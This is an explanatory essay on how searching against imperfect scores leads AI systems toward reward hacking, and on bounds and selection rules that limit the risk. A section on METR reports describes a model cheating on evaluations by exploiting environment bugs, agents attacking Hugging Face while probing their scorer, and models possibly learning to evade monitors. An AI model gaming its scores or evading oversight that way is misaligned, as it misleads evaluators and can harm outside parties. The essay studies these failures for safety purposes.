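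Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, questions whether security is the right comparison. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he observes that most fields manage without a security mindset, including child-rearing, which he considers an important analogue of training an AI. A system in training also has fewer adversaries than a computer system. Yudkowsky responds to such objections that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. One commenter gives the example of players in a home-made role-playing game, who bear its author no ill will but will still use an enormous explosion on the final villain if the rules let them make one from bread, garlic and a cheap potion.

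Rohin Shah, who founded the *Alignment Newsletter*, would rather build AI systems that try to do what people want, so that they never search against their overseers. If that proves impossible, he would keep the systems weak or not build them. He sees defending against a hostile and far more capable system as the last resort.

Shah expects useful systems to absorb common sense and to be uncertain about their exact goal, which would steer them away from strange extremes. Suppose a system gives equal weight to a hundred possible goals, and a bizarre plan scores 100 on one of them and −10 on the other 99. Its average is −8.9, so an ordinary plan that scores 1 on every goal beats it. However, the average is still a score, and if all hundred goals leave out the same thing, the average leaves it out too.

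Yudkowsky agrees that nobody should plan to outwit a superintelligence. He compares such a plan to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. He and Shah disagree about how easy it is to avoid a contest with a superintelligence and how much warning people will get. Shah hopes that failures short of catastrophe will reveal the dangerous cases in time. Yudkowsky thinks that AI capabilities could rise sharply within a year or less. He cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go and surpassed centuries of human play in less than a day. He therefore wants designs that would stay safe even if the system suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. Shah replies that such designs would take far more time and effort, which may not be available.

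AlphaZero is good evidence that a search can become strong very quickly. It provides little evidence about flawed scores, because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won.

### Can anything remove them afterwards?

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues for defence in depth, with work both before and after a system's release, and rejects the idea that one brilliant insight will make AI safe. Each layer of protection misses some harmful options, but a harmful option has to get past every layer. If five independent layers each miss 10% of harmful options, only one in 100,000 gets through. This result depends on the layers being independent. If 1% of harmful options exploit a weakness that all five layers share, at least one in 100 gets through, which is at least 1,000 times as many.

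Layers also protect less when the search can respond to them. In the example with one harmful plan in a trillion, a check that catches 99.9% of harmful plans lets through only one in a thousand of them. But if the system can keep submitting plans until one passes, a search a thousand times larger cancels that protection, so the check adds only ten bits to the selection required. Armstrong describes the same effect in a search that must satisfy a summary measure, then automated checks, then a human inspector, and so ends up optimising for whatever gets past all three.

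Developers can also repair a check after something gets past it. If a language model learns to exploit its reward model, people can give the resulting answers low ratings, and the developers can retrain the reward model on those ratings. After enough rounds, few exploits may be left. This works only for exploits that people recognise as bad answers.

One response to Garrabrant was that humans keep each other in check fairly well without a deep theory of human motivation, and might extend this step by step to more capable AI systems. A defender of the argument replied that software needs the same kind of care against clever people as against a superintelligence, and that the main difference is how much harm a failure does. A bank that loses money to a fraud can compensate its customers and fix the weakness that allowed it. The argument is therefore strongest where the first failure does irreversible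 harm.

### Two investigations by METR

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, encountered the gap between score and true value when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It considers a model to be cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

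| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believes the model's software and research abilities are not far beyond those of other leading systems. If so, most of the 270 hours is error, because it reflects skill at raising the score rather than the ability METR wanted to measure.

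In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of activity. Their data missed a small part of what happened, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their work did not cover earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could review both METR reports before publication, although METR says it stands by its conclusions.

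Both cases fit the argument, since the AI systems put effort into how a score worked instead of the task it was supposed to measure. But neither case shows what caused this behaviour. Training may have rewarded exploits until they became a habit, or the agents may have compared many plans as they worked and chosen those they expected to score best. The instructions may also have contributed, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

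The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address its causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

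GPT-5.6 Sol fits the argument poorly in one respect. The argument is about options so rare that testers never see them, whereas this model cheated often and openly enough for METR to notice. METR finds that somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR credits OpenAI for monitoring the model's internal use extensively and for not training against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such training could have pushed the model to hide its intentions.

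METR would be more worried if future models were seen to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers could cause this unintentionally if they keep changing a model until their monitors stop raising alarms, because a lack of alarms then becomes part of what they are optimising for.

An experiment that varies only the amount of search could help separate the explanations. Researchers could have one fixed model make 1, 10 or 100 independent attempts at each task, keep the highest-scoring attempt and count how often it involved cheating. If 1% of attempts involve cheating and those attempts always score highest, the share of selected attempts that involve cheating would rise from 1% to about 10% and then to about 63%. If training has already made cheating common, the share would be high even with a single attempt. Running the single-attempt test on versions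 of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning would then show whether that training was responsible.

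## How much search is safe, and can that be known in advance?

Picking the best of n options can make any kind of outcome at most n times as likely. For example, if 1% of attempts at a task involve cheating, the highest-scoring of ten attempts will involve cheating at most 10% of the time, however flawed the score is. This limit holds even if nobody can recognise a harmful option, but to get a figure from it, we need to know how common harmful options were before selection.

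### Selection multiplies any probability by at most n

Let p be the probability that a single draw is bad, however we define bad. The winner is one of the n draws, so it can be bad only if at least one of them is bad. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that the winner is bad is at most np.

The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds for any score and any way of picking one of the n draws. The draws needn't be independent. If they are, the winner is bad with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is slightly less than np. The probability reaches that maximum only if bad draws always outscore good ones. If the score is unrelated to whether a draw is bad, the probability stays at p.

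If a disastrous answer has a probability of one in a billion, the expected number of disasters from a system that makes a million decisions by best-of-1,000 could be as high as one. Without selection, it would be 0.001.

The same argument covers harms of different sizes. If the harm from a draw can't be negative, the selected draw's harm is at most the total harm of all n draws, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single draw.

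The bound also gives a limit on n. The expected number of disasters over D decisions stays below r if n is at most r/(Dp). With a million decisions, a p of one in a billion and an r of 0.01, n can be up to 10. If p is one in a trillion, n can be up to 10,000.

Structured search can break this limit. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task and generates 1,000 steps in total. If it uses them to make ten complete attempts and picks one, no sequence of steps becomes more than ten times as likely. If it instead picks the best of ten options at every step, each step can become up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence can become up to 10^100 times as likely.

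### Quantilizers

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a selection rule called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks a random option from the top 1%.

Restricting the choice to the top fraction q of options makes each of them 1/q times as likely and every other option impossible. So no event can become more than 1/q times as likely, and if harm can't be negative, expected harm rises by at most the same factor.

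A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 has the same limit as best-of-1,000 but a slightly higher average score. For normal scores, the top thousandth averages 3.37 SDs above the mean, while the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24. No rule with this limit can achieve a higher average score, because the quantilizer already gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows.

A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw a large pool of candidates and pick at random from the top scorers. Suppose we draw 10,000 candidates, each with probability p of being bad, and pick one of the ten highest scorers. The pool contains 10,000p bad candidates on average. Even if they are all in the top ten, each has only a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the probability of picking a bad candidate is at most 1,000p. If we always took the top scorer, this bound would be 10,000p. Picking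 from the top ten instead lowers the expected score from 3.85 SDs to 3.35.

A penalty on KL divergence gives no such guarantee. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each answer can become, but KL divergence averages over all answers, so a very rare answer can become far more likely with little effect on the divergence. In the earlier power-law example, a shift with a divergence of only 0.00015 made one kind of answer ten million times as likely.

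### What the guarantees need

Both guarantees multiply a starting probability, so they are useful only if disasters are very rare in the base distribution. A random sequence of commands to a chemical plant might cause an accident one time in a hundred, and the best of a hundred sequences could cause one most of the time. A model that imitates careful operators would be a much safer starting point. If earlier training has taught a model to cheat, even a single sample from it isn't safe.

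Averages over many prompts can also mislead. Suppose one prompt in a million has a 0.1% chance of producing a disastrous answer, and the others have none. The average probability is one in a billion, as before. But anyone who finds the dangerous prompt and uses best-of-1,000 on it can get the disastrous answer 63% of the time. The bound still holds for each prompt, but the average may not reflect the risk when users choose their prompts.

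The harm must also come from the selected option alone. If a system has to run each program to score it, a dangerous program can do damage even if it isn't selected. Some harms depend on many decisions together, so the harm from a single draw doesn't include them. For example, one trader can sell a share without much effect, but a thousand copies of the same trading program can cause a crash.

The main drawback of these guarantees is that they limit good outcomes as strictly as bad ones. If a brilliant answer has a probability of one in a billion per draw, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a million decisions. To have a good chance of finding an answer with probability g, we need about 1/g draws, and the bound on selecting a disaster with probability b per draw is then about b/g. If good answers turn up once in a thousand draws and disasters once in a billion, the bound is about one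 in a million. If good answers are as rare as disasters, the bound is about 1, which makes it useless.

### What a small test can show

Setting a search budget from these bounds requires a value for p, the chance that a single answer is bad, and testing gives only a rough upper limit. If a million test answers include no bad ones, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3 in a million. Best-of-1,000 could then still return a bad answer up to 0.3% of the time.

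Testing only the winners takes much less inspection. The same million answers are enough to run best-of-1,000 a thousand times. If all thousand winners are fine, we can again be 95% confident that best-of-1,000 returns a bad answer less than about 0.3% of the time, after inspecting a thousand answers instead of a million. But we still have to generate just as many answers. To show by either method that the risk is below one in a million, we would have to generate about three billion answers and find no bad ones among those we inspect.

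Larger searches also depend on answers that a small test seldom contains. The winner of n draws comes from the top 1/n of the score distribution about 63% of the time, and from the top 3/n about 95% of the time. The winner of a million draws therefore usually comes from the top three in a million, and a test of 10,000 draws has only a 3% chance of including any answer from that range.

Gui and colleagues prove that results from a finite pool of answers cannot establish that a larger search is safe. Suppose two reward models rank answers equally well, except that one gives the top ten-millionth of its scores only to wrong answers. With up to 10,000 draws, the accuracy of the selected answers differs by at most 0.1 percentage points, a difference few tests could detect. With 100 million draws, the flawed model almost always picks a wrong answer.

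The proof shows that the true outcome can fall with further search, but not that a fall is likely or that anyone will search far enough to reach it. In one simulation, the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, whose tails are only slightly heavier than a normal curve's. The true outcome was still improving at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. Once the number of draws, n, is large enough, the winner's advantage over the average shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At 512 draws this factor is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom and 0.81 for 30. With 30 degrees of freedom, it would take about 10^32 draws to reach 0.08.

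We can learn much more from a test about searches no larger than its pool of answers than about larger ones. If we know which of 256 answers to each prompt are right, we can calculate the expected accuracy for every n up to 256 without generating more answers. If accuracy rises to a single peak, the best place to stop is the first n at which another draw doesn't improve it.

To see what might happen when searching more answers than the pool contains, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of wrong answers that score above each threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value, a plot that keeps getting steeper suggests normal errors, a straight line suggests exponential ones, and a plot that flattens out suggests a heavy tail. But the plot can't reveal a rare kind of error that is missing from the pool, and Gui and colleagues advise against assuming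 that a rising accuracy curve will continue past the pool's size.

### Extrapolating from a test

Other researchers do extrapolate, by assuming that the tail continues in a regular way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies this assumption to the queries users send to a model. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with a particular unwanted output. The aim is to predict from a small set of test queries how often much riskier ones will appear after release.

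Elicitation probabilities, the chances that particular queries will produce an unwanted output, give more information than a count of failures. If no query in a test produces the output, the count normally gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, so researchers can distinguish a query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output from one with a one-in-a-billion chance. They can then study how quickly queries become rarer towards the highest of these probabilities.

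Forecasting the worst query that will occur means estimating the maximum of n draws, where each query is a draw and its score is its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour being studied. The researchers also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. They made this forecast only when the true share was less than 1/m, where m is the number of test queries, and none of the test queries exceeded the threshold. Because complete outputs have very small probabilities, they used the probabilities of informative keywords instead.

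They compared two ways of extending the tail. The first fits a log-normal distribution to the data. The second assumes a Gumbel-type tail, where the logarithm of the share of observations above a high threshold falls in nearly a straight line as the threshold rises, at least over a limited range, so one can fit a line to the highest observations and extend it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* reports that the Gumbel method predicted the share of dangerous queries effectively in every setting tested. The log-normal method severely underestimated that share because it moderately underestimated the most extreme elicitation probabilities.

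Misjudging the SD by 10% can make the estimated frequency of an extreme outcome wrong by a factor of 15, because a normal draw exceeds 5 SDs about once in 3.5 million draws and 5.5 SDs about once in 53 million. The factor-n bound is then wrong by the same factor, so a developer who thinks a forecast could be 15 times too low should use a fifteenth as many draws.

These forecasts are also reliable only if users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. People looking for a dangerous prompt don't choose queries at random, and a new kind of query may not follow the fitted tail.

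Another approach is *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method that makes the rare event common and then corrects for it. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of one in a billion under the original model but 1% under an altered one. In 10,000 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be bad. Each bad answer is weighted by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. If that ratio is always one in ten million, adding the weights and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimate of about one in a billion, with a random error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion answers for the same precision. However, if the altered model seldom produces some kinds of harm, the estimate will probably leave them out and be too low.

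### Practical rules

Several simple rules are meant to limit the harm from an imperfect reward model, though none is guaranteed to work. They change either how many answers the system draws or how it picks among them.

| Rule | How it works | What it needs besides the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | stops drawing when more answers seem likely to do harm | nothing |
| Budget cap | limits n for each task and reward model | answers marked right or wrong |
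| Soft best-of-n | picks at random but favours high scores | a setting for how strongly to favour them |
| Caution | lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers | a network trained on typical answers |
| Best-of-Tails | decides for each prompt how strongly to favour high scores | settings chosen in advance |

All of these methods return one of the n answers, so the factor-n bound applies to each. An older remedy is to combine several reward models. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

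### Drawing fewer answers

Yano and colleagues turn their crossover formula into a rule for early stopping. The system fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores of the answers it has drawn so far, and takes the distribution with the higher mean to be that of the right answers. If the other distribution has a larger SD, the system calculates the crossover n* and stops once it has drawn that many answers. It always draws at least 32, because the formula is unreliable for smaller numbers.

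They tested the rule with a planned budget of 8,192 answers:

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs: full budget | Early stopping | Accuracy, reward-hacking pairs: full budget | Early stopping | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
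| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping cut the number of answers by a fifth to a third and hardly changed overall accuracy. On the reward-hacking pairs, however, it recovered only a quarter to a half of the accuracy lost between 256 and 8,192 answers. With the smallest Skywork model, a fixed limit of 256 answers would have kept accuracy on those pairs at 16.3%, but lowered overall accuracy from 37.3% to 35.1%.

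The stopping rule can go wrong when wrong answers have the higher average score, as they did in 11% of cases. It does harm mainly when right answers also have the larger standard deviation, because more draws would then eventually have helped. Only 1.4% of cases met both conditions. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least 1. In their data, this cut the share of cases where stopping could do harm from 1.4% to 0.4%, and kept about four fifths of the cases where it could help.

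Very hard problems may cause more trouble. If only one answer in a thousand is right, the first few hundred scores come almost entirely from wrong answers. The fitted mixture may then separate two kinds of wrong answer, such as long and short ones, in which case the calculated n* has nothing to do with right answers.

Gui and colleagues used actual correctness to set a limit on n. They split the data for each of their 65 combinations of task and reward model in half. If the four top-scoring answers in one half were right less often than average, they chose the limit that worked best on that half from a list of values between 1 and 32. Otherwise they left n at 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half and repeated the process with the halves swapped.

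Compared with always taking the best of 32, the caps raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.68). In the six combinations with a harmful top end, the gain was 9.2 points. Much of this gain came from not using a reward model that ranked programs badly, since in three of those six, any selection by the reward model clearly made results worse.

Ordinary rank accuracy, a simpler check, would have found nearly the same cases as the test of the top four answers. Given one case where the cap clearly helped and one where it didn't, the top-four test told them apart 98% of the time and rank accuracy 97%, a difference that could be chance. But the top-four test also indicates which values of n are at risk.

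Hadi Khalaf and colleagues proposed HedgeTune in 2025. According to Yano and colleagues, it also uses validation data to set the strength of selection. As with a budget cap, how well it works depends on how closely those data match the prompts the system later receives.

### Softer selection

A system can rely less on the top score instead of drawing fewer answers. Soft best-of-n picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(score/λ). It behaves almost like best-of-n when λ is small and picks almost at random when λ is very large. If scores range from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is about 148 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5.

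Gui and colleagues tested a version that uses the answers' ranks instead of their scores. It gained 0.7 points on average across the 65 combinations, which could be chance, and 9.2 points in the six harmful ones. On this evidence, softening the selection works about as well as limiting the number of answers.

Inference-time pessimism, a rule that Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, is milder. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) gives a form of the rule that picks an answer with probability proportional to its score, so an answer that scores 1 is only twice as likely as one that scores 0.5. If scores average 0.5, this rule at most doubles the probability of any answer, the same guarantee as a quantilizer that picks from the top half.

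In tests with up to 1,024 answers, Hsu and colleagues found that this rule avoided the fall in true quality but stopped improving early. Huang's team derived the rule from a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the distribution has moved. The exact solution subtracts a threshold from every score before weighting. The threshold rises as the penalty weakens, which can make the rule very selective. The simplified form leaves out the threshold, so if the tests also used that form, they understate what the original rule can do.

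### Caution about unfamiliar answers

Best-of-n often fails because the winning answer is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) therefore penalises each answer for being unfamiliar. It criticises the method in Huang's paper as too conservative because that method holds back all unusual answers alike.

The method trains a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict how the reward model represents each answer internally. The prediction error is small for familiar answers and large for unfamiliar ones. To choose among n answers, the system subtracts a multiple of each answer's prediction error from its score and picks the answer with the highest result.

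Yu and colleagues tested this on answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They trained the network only on grade-school maths problems, then applied it to harder maths and to BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks.

| Test | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, 512 answers | Both combined, 512 answers | Unfamiliarity penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
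| Grade-school maths | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With 512 answers per grade-school problem, the combined method was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward model alone. The paper's reported gain of 15.5% is a relative figure that compares the method's best result at any n with the reward model's result at 512. The paper also describes accuracy as continuing to rise with n, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

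On the two harder tests, the system did better when it picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score. So the penalty worked largely by replacing a bad reward model. Some of the gain may also come from the format of the answers. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and not in the required format, and the combined score moved it down to 996th place. The fall to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests that many selected answers failed on format, because many of the questions offer only a few choices.

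Yu and colleagues also found that larger networks had about half the prediction error of the small ones but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well. The method is also limited because a mistake that the language model makes often will look familiar, while a truly original solution may not.

### Deciding from the shape of the scores

For each prompt, Best-of-Tails sets its weights between the exponential weights of soft best-of-n and milder linear weights. It does this by measuring how closely the highest scores cluster near the maximum possible score. It uses nearly linear weights when many answers score near the maximum, and nearly exponential weights when high scores are rare.

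Hsu and colleagues call the case where many answers have high scores "heavy-tailed", but they don't mean a power law, since their scores lie between 0 and 1. They argue that in this case, pushing for the highest score adds little and risks picking an overrated answer. When high scores are rare, a rule that favours them only mildly would seldom find them. They derive this from upper bounds on the loss, so they establish which rule has the better guarantee, but not which one gives better answers.

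They tested the method with four reward models on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. In their curves, it reached higher true quality than the linear rule, and true quality did not fall as it did with best-of-n. They caution that tail measurements are noisy with fewer than 50 answers.

The larger difficulty is that the method uses only scores, which can't show whether a group of high-scoring answers is right or wrong. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap would help from the spread of the top scores, and their success rate was 36%, worse than guessing. However, their measure of the tail differed from the one in Best-of-Tails, and they lacked the data for a controlled comparison between the two. In most tests of Best-of-Tails, the halfway point was also set at the median prompt, so about half the prompts got weights nearer the linear end whether or not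 the reward model was reliable.

### Common mistakes and rare disasters

The tests of these rules mostly measured accuracy, and wrong answers are common enough to measure. A rule that raises accuracy from 71% to 81% may not make a one-in-a-billion event any less likely, and none of these experiments was large enough to show whether it does. For such events, the factor-n bound is still the main reason to limit n.

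Suppose accuracy peaks at 64 answers per request, and the forecast probability of a disaster is one in a billion per answer. Over a million requests, the bound allows up to 0.064 expected disasters. If the true probability is ten times the forecast, the bound rises to 0.64. A developer who can't accept that risk has to draw fewer than the 64 answers that maximise accuracy.

Drawing fewer answers sacrifices the least accuracy when n is large, because accuracy levels off while the bound on risk keeps rising in proportion to n. With the largest Skywork model in Yano's data, going from 32 answers to 64 raised overall accuracy by 1.0 point and the bound by 32p. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 raised accuracy by 0.5 points and the bound by 4,096p, an increase in the bound more than 250 times as large for each point gained.
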